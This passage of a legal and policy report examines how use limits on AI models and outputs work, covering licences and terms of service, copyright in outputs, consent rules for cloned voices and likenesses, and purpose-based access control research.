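| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

Article 25 is among the postponed rules, so an employer that screens CVs with a general-purpose chatbot cannot become a provider under it before December 2027. Until then, the chatbot's terms of service may be the clearest limit on this use apart from data protection and employment law.

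### Licences and terms of service

A responsible-AI licence, or RAIL, lets people use, modify and share a model except for listed purposes. Stable Diffusion's developers released the first version of the image generator in 2022 under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, one of the best-known RAILs. The licence still applies to copies of that model. It forbids using the model to give medical advice or to make fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

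An acceptable-use policy lists forbidden uses. A provider that runs the model on its own computers can change this policy for future use, look for violations and close accounts. Some developers, such as Meta with its Llama models, attach a policy to downloadable weights instead.

Most of these licences and policies allow any use they do not list as prohibited. A non-commercial licence prohibits commercial use by default, though sometimes this restriction covers only the model and not its outputs. Black Forest Labs licenses the weights of its image model FLUX.1 dev for non-commercial use but lets users sell the pictures they make with it.

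Some clauses apply to the user's conduct with the model, while others try to control the output afterwards.

| Licence or terms | Clause | What it tries to control |
|---|---|---|
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | No use "to provide medical advice" | The model |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | "No use of the output can contravene any provision" of the licence | The output |
| Llama 4 Community License | Anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama outputs must begin its name with "Llama" | The output and a new model |
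| OpenAI's terms for individual users | No using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" | The output |
| OpenAI's terms for individual users | No using output about a person for purposes with a "legal or material impact on that person" | The output and its context of use |

OpenAI's last clause is unusually close to a use-bound permission, because whether it allows a text to be used depends on what the user does to somebody else. Its examples include housing, so it covers a letting agent using a personal account, even though Annex III does not. But OpenAI's separate usage policies forbid automating high-stakes decisions without human review, which suggests that reviewed decisions are acceptable. A letting agent who read both documents would not know whether checking the summary herself was enough.

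### Why the limits usually stop at the first user

Suppose a designer uses Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a crowded hospital and sells it to a magazine, which prints it beside a false story meant to ruin the hospital. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids spreading false information to harm others and makes the designer accountable for later uses of her output. But the magazine never accepted the licence, which does not require her to attach its terms to the picture.

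A contract generally binds only the people who agree to it. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced a licence packaged with a telephone database on disc, but observed that it would not bind someone who found a copy in the street. AI outputs also reach people who may have no contract with the provider. In 2023, researchers trained the chatbot Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted to a sharing website. The researchers described their demonstration as subject to OpenAI's terms, although a person who downloads a posted conversation has not necessarily accepted them.

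A company that pays an OpenAI customer to collect outputs for a competing model may still be liable for inducing the customer to break the contract. A provider can also require business customers to impose its limits on their own users. But those limits bind only people who agree to them, so they don't bind someone who gets the output after another user has published it without conditions.

### Does anyone own the output?

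Copyright could solve this problem because it can be enforced against people who never signed anything. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. If a provider owned the copyright in an output, it might use similar conditions to limit copying by strangers.

Many outputs have no copyright, however. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that an AI system cannot be the author of a work. The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that prompts alone generally do not give a user enough control to be the author. By contrast, the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image in 2023 because the user had made creative choices in selecting and refining his prompts and settings.

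If an output is protected by copyright, the user will usually own that copyright. OpenAI's terms assign any rights OpenAI has in an output to the user, and the Stable Diffusion licence disclaims rights in outputs. Providers do this because customers want to own what they make, but it removes the strongest basis for conditions that would still apply when the output is passed on. A user who has added enough of her own work could rely on her own copyright to license the result for some purposes only.

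Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that model weights may not qualify for copyright either, since an automated process produces them. On this view, licences for weights depend mainly on contract, and US copyright law may override contracts that try to recreate copyright where none exists. European law is more favourable to such contracts. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the CJEU held that a website operator could restrict the use of an unprotected database by contract. A provider may therefore be able to limit what its customer does with an output that nobody owns, but it has no contract with the magazine.

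### Adoption, compliance and enforcement

Use restrictions are common but far from standard. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) reports that roughly 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted responsible-AI licences (RAILs) by the end of 2023. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) examined 1.7 million model repositories on the sharing platform Hugging Face and found licences for almost 650,000. Of these, 12.1% (about 79,000) used a RAIL and 61.5% used an open-source licence. More than a million repositories had no licence.

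The restrictions also differ in wording. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* compares 25 clauses across popular licences and finds that developers have added, removed and rewritten them. A company that combines several models may therefore have to work out whether similar bans cover the same uses. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* recommends standard clauses, with room for special restrictions in fields such as medicine.

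There is less evidence on compliance. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), by James Jewitt and colleagues, traced licences from datasets to models to software and found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application removed restrictive clauses by putting the application under a permissive licence. This suggests that many developers fail to pass on restrictions, but it does not show how many people use the applications in ways the original licence forbade.

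Enforcement depends heavily on who runs the model. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that, since it began public reporting in February 2024, it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its usage policies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. Anthropic could close the accounts but not recover the outputs. These figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic and include only the violations they noticed.

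Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot from a Llama model. Meta said its policy forbade this, but it could not switch off a model the researchers had already downloaded. No widely known court judgment has enforced the use restrictions in a Responsible AI License (RAIL). Licensors may find violations hard to detect, and those who give a model away may also struggle to prove a financial loss.

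### Should open licences restrict use?

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software, rejects licences that discriminate against "fields of endeavor". Under that definition, a model whose licence bans using it for medical advice is not open source, even if anyone can download it. Free-software advocates also worry that each developer will add its own moral or commercial restrictions, until nobody can safely combine different people's work. Criminals will ignore the licence, and a cautious hospital may abandon a useful project because its lawyers cannot tell where medical information ends and medical advice begins.

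*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022), by Danish Contractor and colleagues, defended use restrictions as an alternative for developers who might otherwise keep their work private for fear of misuse. On this view, a restricted release gives people more freedom than no release, and a written ban can influence companies that care about their reputation or want to avoid lawsuits. Supporters can also point out that a model can do far more harmful things than most of the software the open-source definition was written for.

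Much of the disagreement depends on what a developer would do without a restricted licence. The licence makes more research possible if the developer would otherwise keep the model private, but its restrictions mostly burden people who obey them if the developer would otherwise use an open-source licence. Major developers have released important models under open-source licences. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the permissive MIT licence, and OpenAI used the Apache licence, which is also permissive, for its gpt-oss models. Developers who do restrict use should at least stop calling the result open source, because that label implies that users need not check which uses are allowed.

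### Who sets, varies and enforces the limit

| | GDPR | AI Act | Licence or terms of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The controller, within the law, and the data subject where it relies on consent | Legislators set the bans and high-risk list, and the provider states the intended purpose | The developer or provider |
| Who can vary it | The controller if a new use is compatible, the data subject by consenting or withdrawing, or legislators | Legislators, and for the Annex III list also the Commission | The parties, though most users can only accept or leave |
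| Who can enforce it | Data protection authorities and data subjects | Public authorities | The other party to the contract |
| Default for unlisted uses | Compatibility test, or new consent | Allowed, subject to other laws | Usually allowed |

The AI Act's limits are slower to change than a contract's, but harder for a powerful customer to avoid. The European Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III under certain conditions, but a new ban needs legislation. Meta, by contrast, made an exception to Llama's ban on military use for US national security agencies in November 2024, days after Reuters reported on the Chinese chatbot. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, with bargaining power that an ordinary customer lacks, pressed Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the department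 designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

The person affected by an output has the least influence over a contract. A tenant whom a letting agent rejects because of a ChatGPT summary normally cannot enforce OpenAI's terms, even though the clause about decisions seems designed to protect people like her. She can use her GDPR rights if the agent processed her personal data. She could also complain about an AI Act violation to a market surveillance authority, which can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover for a banned practice. But the Act generally does not let her decide which uses to permit. The ban on intimate deepfakes is an exception because it makes the use's lawfulness depend on the depicted person's consent.

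## Consent to specific uses of a cloned voice or likeness

An actor whose voice a producer wants to clone has much more control over how the output is used than the rejected tenant does. Listeners can recognise her voice, and the producer usually needs her agreement, so she can allow some uses of the clone and refuse others. This is the closest existing practice to granular consent for AI outputs.

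A company covered by the GDPR is legally required to follow purpose limitation when it clones the voice or face of an identifiable living person. American statutes on cloning and the performers' union agreements are also binding, but they regulate contracts rather than personal data, so they are only analogous to purpose limitation.

### California's "reasonably specific description"

California's Assembly Bill 2602, now California's *Labor Code section 927*, applies to performances recorded since 1 January 2025. It covers digital replicas, meaning highly realistic computer-generated versions of a voice or likeness that people can readily identify as a particular person's. A clause in a contract for someone's services is unenforceable for a new performance by a replica if all of these conditions are met:

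- the clause lets the replica do work that the person would otherwise have done in person;
- the clause lacks a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses";
- neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person in the way the law requires.

The lawyer must have negotiated the replica rights, and the commercial terms must be clear and conspicuous in a document the person signed or initialled. A union counts if it represents people who do that kind of work and its collective agreement expressly covers digital replicas.

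A clause is unenforceable only if all the conditions are met, so one that allows any use at all can still bind an actor whose lawyer negotiated it. A good lawyer can get her more money for such a broad permission, but the law does not guarantee that she will know what uses she is permitting.

A missing description also does not matter if the use is consistent with the contract and with the "fundamental character" of what the performer recorded. A studio could probably use a replica to replace a muffled line in a film she acted in, but it would have more trouble justifying the use of a replica to put her character in a car advertisement.

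If the replica clause is unenforceable, the rest of the contract remains in force, including any promise to work exclusively for the producer. The section sets no fine, and an actor whose replica appears without valid permission has to sue under another law, such as California's right of publicity, which covers commercial uses of a person's voice and likeness.

AB 2602 does not give examples of a "reasonably specific description." According to the Joint Policy Committee (2024), which bargains for the advertising industry, the phrase mirrors the film and television agreement that the performers' union SAG-AFTRA signed in 2023. The Motion Picture Association at first opposed the bill because it might interfere with ordinary post-production, but became neutral after legislators amended it. Perkins Coie also describes a second California law, which restricts replicas of people who have died.

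### New York's version

New York has almost the same rule, set out in the New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025). It defines a replica as a copy so close that a layperson could not readily distinguish it from the real voice or likeness. A slightly mechanical clone that listeners recognise at once might therefore fall outside the New York law, and might not be realistic enough for California's either.

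The New York drafters also put an extra "not" into the condition about lawyers. Read literally, the condition makes a clause more likely to be void if a lawyer negotiated it in clear terms than if the terms were hidden, which the legislature cannot have meant. A court would probably read the condition as if it matched California's. In December 2025 New York also widened liability for replicas of dead performers, according to MSK's *New York State Legislature’s Preliminary Response to AI*.

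### The performers' union agreements

The union agreements are much more detailed than either statute. Under the 2023 film and television terms, explained in SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a producer cannot obtain blanket consent. It must describe the intended use, and the performer must sign or initial that part separately. The producer must ask again before using the replica in a different film, and cannot obtain that consent when it first hires her. The exception is a planned set of films, such as a trilogy, if the producer identifies each film, describes the use and employs her on all of them.

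When a producer uses a replica in the film it was made for, the producer estimates how many days the performer would have worked and generally pays her for those days. To use the replica in another film, the producer negotiates a price with her, which can't be lower than the minimum daily rate. Her consent does not automatically end when she dies. If she never consented, the producer has to ask her estate or the union.

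SAG-AFTRA's members approved a new agreement on 4 June 2026, with Screen Daily reporting 91.4% in favour. It runs from July 2026 to June 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists several changes to the replica rules:

- The protections now expressly cover replicas made from ordinary film footage, without a scan.
- A producer that uses a replica it did not create must pay at least the daily minimum, and residuals where a human performance would earn them.
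- A producer may alter a performance without fresh consent only within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". "Scripted" now refers only to a script the performer received by the last day she performed the scene.
- For films that begin shooting from July 2027, a producer needs consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica.

The change on dubbing reverses the default for unlisted uses. Producers could previously dub without asking, but will now have to ask first.

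The new agreement also addresses a weakness of AI licences, which usually don't bind later recipients of an output. A producer that transfers a replica remains responsible for the union's protections unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner accepts the same obligations in writing. This works because film studios are few and expect to deal with the union again.

Video games have their own agreement, which runs until October 2028. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, the employer pays for a cloned voice by the line, at about ten words per line. When hiring a performer, the employer generally cannot ask for consent to use the clone in future games, although Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* reports an exception for planned franchises. Within 90 days of a game's release, the employer must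 report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay.

These protections apply only when a performer can be recognised. The games agreement covers a replica only if it is "objectively identifiable" as a particular performer. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) notes that the agreement does not clearly define this phrase. If a company blends twenty voices until nobody can recognise any of them, these rules give none of the performers a say.

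Consent can also be a condition of getting the job. SAG-AFTRA told members in its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* that a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't be scanned. An established actor may be able to negotiate, but detailed consent terms may only tell a newcomer more precisely what she has to accept.

### One clause in three versions

Suppose a voice actor lets a producer clone her voice. The contract could describe the permitted uses in any of these ways:

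| Clause | What it permits | What it leaves uncertain | Cost of renegotiating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Any use in any medium" | An audiobook, a political message, a voice assistant or anything else | Whether it binds her at all | If it is valid, the producer pays nothing for new uses, and she must buy back any she regrets |
| "Advertising" | Advertisements for any company and product, with any script | Political campaigns, sponsored podcasts, announcements in shops | Nothing for another advertisement, but a negotiation or a dispute over doubtful cases |
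| "Two 30-second radio advertisements for product P in 2027" | Two advertisements | Streaming, shorter edits, the script, and whether 2027 refers to recording or broadcasting | A new agreement, and usually a fee, for each addition |

A clause allowing "any use in any medium" is risky in California or New York unless the actor had a lawyer or a union, even though it looks like the producer's best option. If the clause is unenforceable, the producer may not find out until it has built a whole campaign on the actor's voice, and it would then have to negotiate with an actor who knows how much it needs her.

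"Advertising" is harder to assess. Someone who would gladly advertise bread may refuse to advertise gambling, and the word covers both. An unrepresented actor would have a good argument that "advertising" is not a reasonably specific description, because it names neither a product nor a medium. The Article 29 Working Party thought the similar phrase "marketing purposes" was usually too vague for the GDPR.

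The clause about product P protects her best, but it requires the parties to talk more often. The union's agreement on audio advertisements, SAG-AFTRA (2025), gives some idea of the prices. A third advertisement made with the clone would generally cost one and a half session fees, plus fees for broadcasting it. A year's use on websites, social media and streaming audio costs $1,529.44 before the agreement's annual increases.

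Smaller changes should cost less. When performers record small updates in person during the original session, such as a different dealer's name, the same agreement sets a rate of $123.37 per re-recording, before increases. A narrow clause on cloning needs a similar arrangement, or the parties will have to renegotiate for changes as small as a new telephone number.

The union also allows consent that is narrower than "advertising" but broader than two named advertisements. The performer can consent in advance to further advertisements for the same advertiser and product line if the producer describes them and starts making them while it may still use the original. A use that goes beyond the description needs new consent. The producer also may not make the clone say anything "that could be offensive to a reasonable person" unless the description expressly includes it.

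None of the three clauses covers what happens to the clone itself afterwards. The audio agreement treats the clone as a computer program, separate from the advertisements made with it. Once the producer's right to keep the program ends, the producer must delete every copy and confirm this to the performer within 90 days, but may keep the finished advertisements. If a contract limited only the advertisements, the producer would still have a program that could make more of them.

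### Cloned voices under the GDPR

A recording of a recognisable voice is personal data, but it counts as biometric data under Article 9 only if someone processes it technically to identify a person uniquely, as when a bank checks a caller's voice. The same is true of pictures of a face. Cloning software often reduces a voice to a set of numbers that captures how it differs from others. Those numbers might also be enough to identify the speaker, but a producer that uses them only to generate speech can argue that Article 9 does not apply.

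In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB gives a model adapted to mimic one person's voice as an example of one that is never anonymous. Purpose limitation therefore still applies to a voice clone after training, but may no longer apply to the depression detector trained on patients' recordings. If an advertising agency sells the clone to a games company, the agency has to justify the sale, and the games company needs its own purpose and legal basis.

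A producer could rely on the actor's consent or on necessity for its contract with her. She can withdraw consent at any time, even after the producer has paid for a year of broadcasts, so many producers will prefer to rely on the contract. They can do so only if they need the clone to perform the contract, and a contract to make two radio advertisements does not make it necessary to use her voice in a video game. Consent must be specific, and "any use in any medium" is too vague. Her consent might also not be freely given if the producer would hire her only if she agreed to the cloning.

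### Denmark's likeness bill

A Danish bill would give people a more direct right against imitations by forbidding others to share realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice without their consent. Culture minister Zenia Stampe introduced it on 8 October 2026. She hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The bill has taken longer than planned. Nine parties agreed on the idea in June 2025, according to a Danish Ministry of Culture document. *Copyright extension* (Teilmann-Lock, 2025) gives 31 March 2026 as the original starting date, and the European Parliament's research service later expected the bill to take effect in July (EPRS, 2026).

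The proposal covers ordinary people as well as performers, but gives performances extra protection. In the 2025 draft, this protection lasted for 50 years after the performer's death, so it would partly fill the gap that the GDPR leaves. It would also bind people who had never signed a contract with the performer. People could report unlawful imitations to online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, and a main aim of the proposal is to make platforms remove them quickly.

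Denmark's bill would keep satire legal, but Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that this exception would not cover misinformation that seriously endangers others. Stampe expects courts to find it hard to distinguish satire from such misinformation. Somebody turned a photo from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak, and she did not think labelling it satire made it harmless.

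The 2025 draft required a performer's consent but did not specify how precisely that consent must describe the use. An actor who had signed an "any use" clause might therefore gain little from the new right, unless contract law or the GDPR invalidated the clause.

Bernt Hugenholtz, a copyright scholar, criticised Denmark and the Netherlands for basing their deepfake bills on copyright law. Denmark's parliament, the Folketinget (2025), published a parliamentary question about this criticism. The question was why a law meant to stop sharing belonged in a system that normally encourages sharing through licences and payment. This is less of a problem for voice actors, who want to sell some uses, than for most other people, who want the imitation to disappear.

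In 2025, Italy made it a crime to cause someone unjust harm by spreading a deceptive deepfake of them without their consent. In the United States, the NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a national right over digital replicas, require licences to describe the intended uses, and limit licences granted by living adults to ten years. The EU's ban on AI systems that make intimate deepfakes without consent covers only one kind of imitation. In Britain, the performers' union Equity is relying on bargaining. Wiggin's *AI and the Creative Industries* quotes Equity's demand for "no less than the global industry standard".

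### When companies go beyond the consent

A recent dispute began when two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sold recordings through the freelance website Fiverr for $1,200 and $400 respectively. They allege that the buyers told Lehrman the recordings were for academic research and told Sage they were test scripts for radio advertisements. The buyers worked for Lovo, an AI company that allegedly sold clones of both voices under other names.

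In July 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed the actors' trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. It let them continue with claims for breach of contract and under the state's privacy and consumer protection laws. The ruling did not decide whether their allegations were true. But the buyers' brief written statements about research and test scripts gave the court a stated purpose to compare with the later sales.

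In 2024, the Beijing Internet Court held that owning the copyright in a recording does not give the owner permission to clone the speaker's voice. A voice actor had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which passed the recordings to a software company, and a text-to-speech product later used a clone of the actor's voice. The court awarded the actor 250,000 yuan.

In 2025 the voice artist Gayanne Potter discovered that the train operator ScotRail was using a synthetic announcer based on her recordings. She objected that she had made the recordings for other purposes, while ReadSpeaker, the company that had recorded her, maintained that her contract covered the use. ScotRail later said it would replace the voice, but no judgment settled what her contract allowed.

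Courts can also order people to pay for using a voice or likeness without consent. In August 2025 a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000, based on what a licence would have cost, for using an AI imitation of a well-known dubbing actor in two videos. But if courts award only the ordinary licence fee, a company has little financial reason to ask beforehand, because it pays about the same if caught and nothing otherwise.

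### Why specific consent works for performers

A producer that wants to use an actor's voice or likeness asks her about a few uses, one at a time. Planet49's lottery entrants, by contrast, would have faced hundreds of decisions that earned them nothing if they had been given a separate choice for each company and purpose. The actor has a reason to read the description of each use because it affects her fee. The producer has a reason to write the description properly because the producer may otherwise lose the right to use an expensive recording.

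Limits on the use of a cloned voice or likeness are easier to enforce because people can recognise themselves. An actor who hears her own voice in an advertisement she never agreed to can complain, and a likeness law may let her sue a company she has no contract with. If a magazine prints a generated picture of an invented hospital, nobody can tell from the picture which licence applied to it. The actor still has to come across the advertisement, though. Lehrman found out because he happened to hear what sounded like his own voice on a podcast. The union agreements make discovery depend less on luck, because a performer can ask the producer for a copy of any advertisement made with her replica, and games companies must report which characters used one.

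### A voice that can say anything

Consent to specific uses fails when nobody knows in advance what the clone will say. An actor can read the script of a radio advertisement before she agrees to it, but a voice assistant's words depend on what its users ask, and they may be trying to embarrass the assistant's owner.

In May 2025 Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its game *Fortnite*, using a clone of the late James Earl Jones's voice with his family's consent. Players soon got the character to swear, and Epic quickly changed the software to stop it. The family had consented to a named character in a named game, which is more specific than consenting to "advertising", but it had not approved the swearing. SAG-AFTRA also filed a complaint with the US labour board, arguing that an Epic subsidiary had replaced performers' work without negotiating with the union.

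The union's games agreement deals with this problem partly through price. GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract* reports a minimum of 7.5 times the standard rate for putting a chatbot with a performer's voice into a game. The consent form must also tell the performer whether her replica will generate dialogue live and whether it will have to handle material such as profanity or racial slurs. Performers can normally suspend their consent during a strike, but according to Slator they cannot once a live voice has been built into a game.

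The higher fee pays the performer for the risk, but she still does not know what she will be heard saying. Her contract can describe the service that uses her voice by naming the game and the character, banning certain subjects and setting an end date. But whether the voice insults a child or recommends a medicine depends on the model, its filters and the person talking to it. A performer who cares what her voice says needs a way to have it switched off, because no contract can cover every sentence.

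## Expressing and checking use limits in software

A contract can limit a cloned voice to two radio advertisements, but somebody has to notice if the clone is used elsewhere. Software could help detect this if people wrote the limit in a form it can process. Computer scientists have worked on such software since the early 2000s, mostly for personal data in company databases. Their systems can compare a stated purpose with a list of permitted ones, but establishing the real purpose is much harder.

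Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build purpose limitation into their systems through suitable technical and organisational measures. It does not prescribe the techniques below, but a controller can use them to comply. Article 25 does not cover outputs that contain no personal data, so the techniques apply to those outputs only by analogy unless a contract or another law requires them.

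### A tree of purposes

Ordinary access control determines which user may read or change which file. Privacy policies usually limit the purpose for which data may be used. For example, a company may promise to use addresses "for billing" without restricting which staff may see them. In *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (2004), Byun, Bertino and Li therefore proposed attaching purposes to the data. Byun and Li published a journal version under the same title in 2008.

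The company first arranges its purposes in a tree, from general to specific. This is a slightly simplified version of the tree in the 2004 report:

- General purpose
  - Administration
    - Profiling
    - Analysis
  - Purchase
  - Shipping
  - Marketing
    - Direct marketing
      - Email
        - Special offers
        - Service updates
      - Phone
      - Post
    - Third-party marketing

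Each piece of data carries a set of allowed purposes, A, and a set of prohibited purposes, P. The database expands both sets:

- A* contains every purpose in A and everything below it in the tree.
- P* contains every purpose in P, everything below it and everything above it.

A request for purpose x succeeds only if x is in A* and not in P*. A prohibition therefore overrides a permission.

Suppose a customer allows administration and direct marketing but prohibits email. Five employees ask for her contact details:

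| Purpose stated in the request | In A*? | In P*? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Yes | No | Access |
| Phone | Yes | No | Access |
| Special offers | Yes | Yes | Refusal |
| Direct marketing | Yes | Yes | Refusal |
| Shipping | No | No | Refusal |

The fourth request fails even though the customer allowed direct marketing, because an employee who got her details for "direct marketing" in general could use them to send an email. The employee has to name a more specific purpose. Under the rule in *Messaging with Purpose Limitation* (2021), however, prohibitions pass only down the tree, so the same request would succeed.

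Shipping fails the check because the customer never mentioned it, so unlisted uses are forbidden by default. A company can reverse that default by allowing "general purpose" and listing exceptions. It can also change what people have allowed by changing the tree. If it later adds "training a chatbot" under "analysis", the check will permit training on the data of every customer who allowed administration, without anyone asking them. Whoever maintains the tree in effect decides which new uses are compatible with the old ones. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) describes a system from 2020 that makes these decisions explicit by building its tree from compatibility relationships in a configuration file. A person must still make the judgment that Article 6(4) requires, and the software then applies it to every request.

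Byun and colleagues represent each purpose as one bit, so the database needs only two simple operations to check a request. A company can label a whole table, a column, a row or a single entry, which lets it record a different choice for each customer. Labelling every entry triples the number of columns, but Byun and colleagues expected companies to need this only for data that customers have a choice about. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) added a third category for purposes allowed only under certain conditions.

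The database also has to learn the purpose of each request. Byun and colleagues considered three ways:

- The employee states it.
- The company registers each program with a purpose, so that anything the shipping program requests counts as shipping. This fails for programs that do several jobs.
- The system infers it from the circumstances, such as the employee's department and the time of day.

They chose the first, but admitted that it "requires complete trust on the users". They also planned to check stated purposes against the employee's role. This would stop a warehouse worker from claiming to do marketing, but not a marketing manager from giving marketing as the purpose for looking up a former partner.

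### When an action is for a purpose

An auditor trying to catch the marketing manager needs a definition of purpose that does not depend on what people declare. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) defines an action as being for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose as well as possible. The plan need not succeed, so a doctor who orders a test to reach a diagnosis has ordered it for treatment even if the test finds nothing.

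They represent planning as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions with uncertain results. It has these parts:

- a set of states, such as "the X-ray is unclear";
- a set of actions, such as sending the X-ray to a specialist;
- the probability t(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward r(s, a), which measures how much the action serves the purpose;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards worth less.

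The best achievable value of a state is then

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ t(s, a, s′) × V(s′) ],

where the sum covers all the states that might follow. An action serves the purpose only if it achieves this maximum. Tschantz and colleagues also exclude redundant actions, which someone could leave out without serving the purpose any less.

In their example, a hospital physician also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. Hospital rules let him send patients' records there only for treatment, but he profits from each referral. He takes an X-ray of a patient and has a 90% chance of being able to make a diagnosis from it immediately. Otherwise he has to send it to his practice, whose test has an 80% chance of leading to a diagnosis. A diagnosis is worth 12 and everything else is worth nothing.

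With γ = 0.9, an immediate diagnosis from a clear X-ray is worth 12. Sending the image away first delays the diagnosis and reduces its value to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so no plan that aims only at treatment would include the referral. If the X-ray is unclear, sending it is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the best plan includes the referral.

An auditor compares the hospital's log with everything that a person pursuing the purpose might have done. What the comparison proves depends on the type of rule:

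| Rule | The log fits no optimal plan for the named purpose | The log fits at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Use *only for* treatment | Violation | Inconclusive |
| Use *not for* profit | Compliance | Inconclusive |

If a log shows that a physician made a referral after a clear X-ray, it therefore proves a violation of the treatment rule. A referral after an unclear X-ray doesn't show whether the physician obeyed the rule, because one who wanted only the fee would have sent that image too. Tschantz and colleagues consider it "practically impossible" to prove that someone obeyed an only-for rule, since another motive could nearly always explain the same behaviour. They take some comfort in the fact that a person with another motive would at least be doing the right things.

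They also tested whether ordinary people understand purpose this way. They paid participants on an online platform to read four versions of a story in which a hospital case worker shares a patient's record with a specialist. Hospital policy allowed this only for treatment. Of the 187 people whose answers they kept, 95% thought the case worker had obeyed the policy when the plan was to treat the patient but treatment failed. When the plan was to cut costs but the treatment succeeded, 71% thought the case worker had broken the policy, though 24% disagreed. The story stated the plan, which may have pushed participants towards judging by it.

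#### Detecting the use of information

An auditor who can see that a company looked up some information still may not know whether the company used it. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, a sequel by Tschantz and colleagues, describes an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing and can show one of three advertisements. The first is worth 9 when a woman sees it and 3 when a man does, the second is worth 7 for everyone, and the third is worth 3 when a woman sees it and 9 when a man does. If the network ignores gender, it can expect an average of 6 from the first or third, so it should always show the second. If it keeps showing women the first and men the third, the auditor can conclude that it used gender, without seeing its software or reasoning.

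This method could in principle expose some forbidden uses of AI outputs. The letting agency that summarises applicants' online posts might claim that it ignores the summaries when choosing tenants. An auditor could compare its choices with those of an agency that had only the applicants' incomes and references. But the auditor would need the agency's records and a good model of how agencies choose, and a modest effect would be easy to miss.

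#### From purposes to simpler rules

The method does not scale well. In one experiment on an ordinary laptop of the time, a model with 1,088 states took up to 27 seconds to check, and a model with 16,250 states took up to 70 minutes. Even the larger model covered only a physician who could remember three previous actions.

The model also works poorly when someone pursues several purposes at once. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), by the same researchers, gives the example of a man from Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and a conference lecture in Washington. He would drive if he were attending only one, but he has to fly to attend both. The model classifies each flight as being for both events, although nobody would expect the conference to pay for his flight to New York.

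Tschantz and colleagues suggest using purposes mainly to design rules that are easier to check. Instead of investigating motives, a hospital could forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion. A regional database might give physicians access to the records of patients they will probably never meet. Where a physician has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing a typical patient, reading that patient's record would have to improve treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying general medical literature. The database could therefore let physicians read a record only if they have reason to expect the patient. A computer can apply this rule, although it will catch some innocent people and miss some guilty ones.

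*Privacy through Accountability* describes a similar division of work in software that checks hospital logs against American health privacy law. The software automatically decides whether someone met a time limit, but leaves questions about purposes and beliefs to be checked by other means.

### Permissions that travel with content

All these checks happen inside one organisation, but AI outputs move between organisations, so a permission would have to travel with them. The history of web privacy shows how this can fail.

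In 2002 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's standards body, adopted the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P). A website described its data practices, including its purposes, in code, and the visitor's browser compared them with the visitor's preferences. As Byun and colleagues observed, the standard helped companies make promises but did nothing to ensure that companies kept them when handling data in their databases. Many of the promises were also inaccurate. Internet Explorer blocked some cookies from sites without a satisfactory short policy, which gave sites a reason to publish one whether or not it was true. *Token Attempt* (2010), by Pedro Leon and colleagues, found errors in the short policies of 11,176 of 33,139 websites. Most other browsers never supported P3P properly, and the W3C declared it obsolete in 2018. The advertising industry's consent strings have a similar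 weakness, because a company can receive a refusal and process the data anyway.

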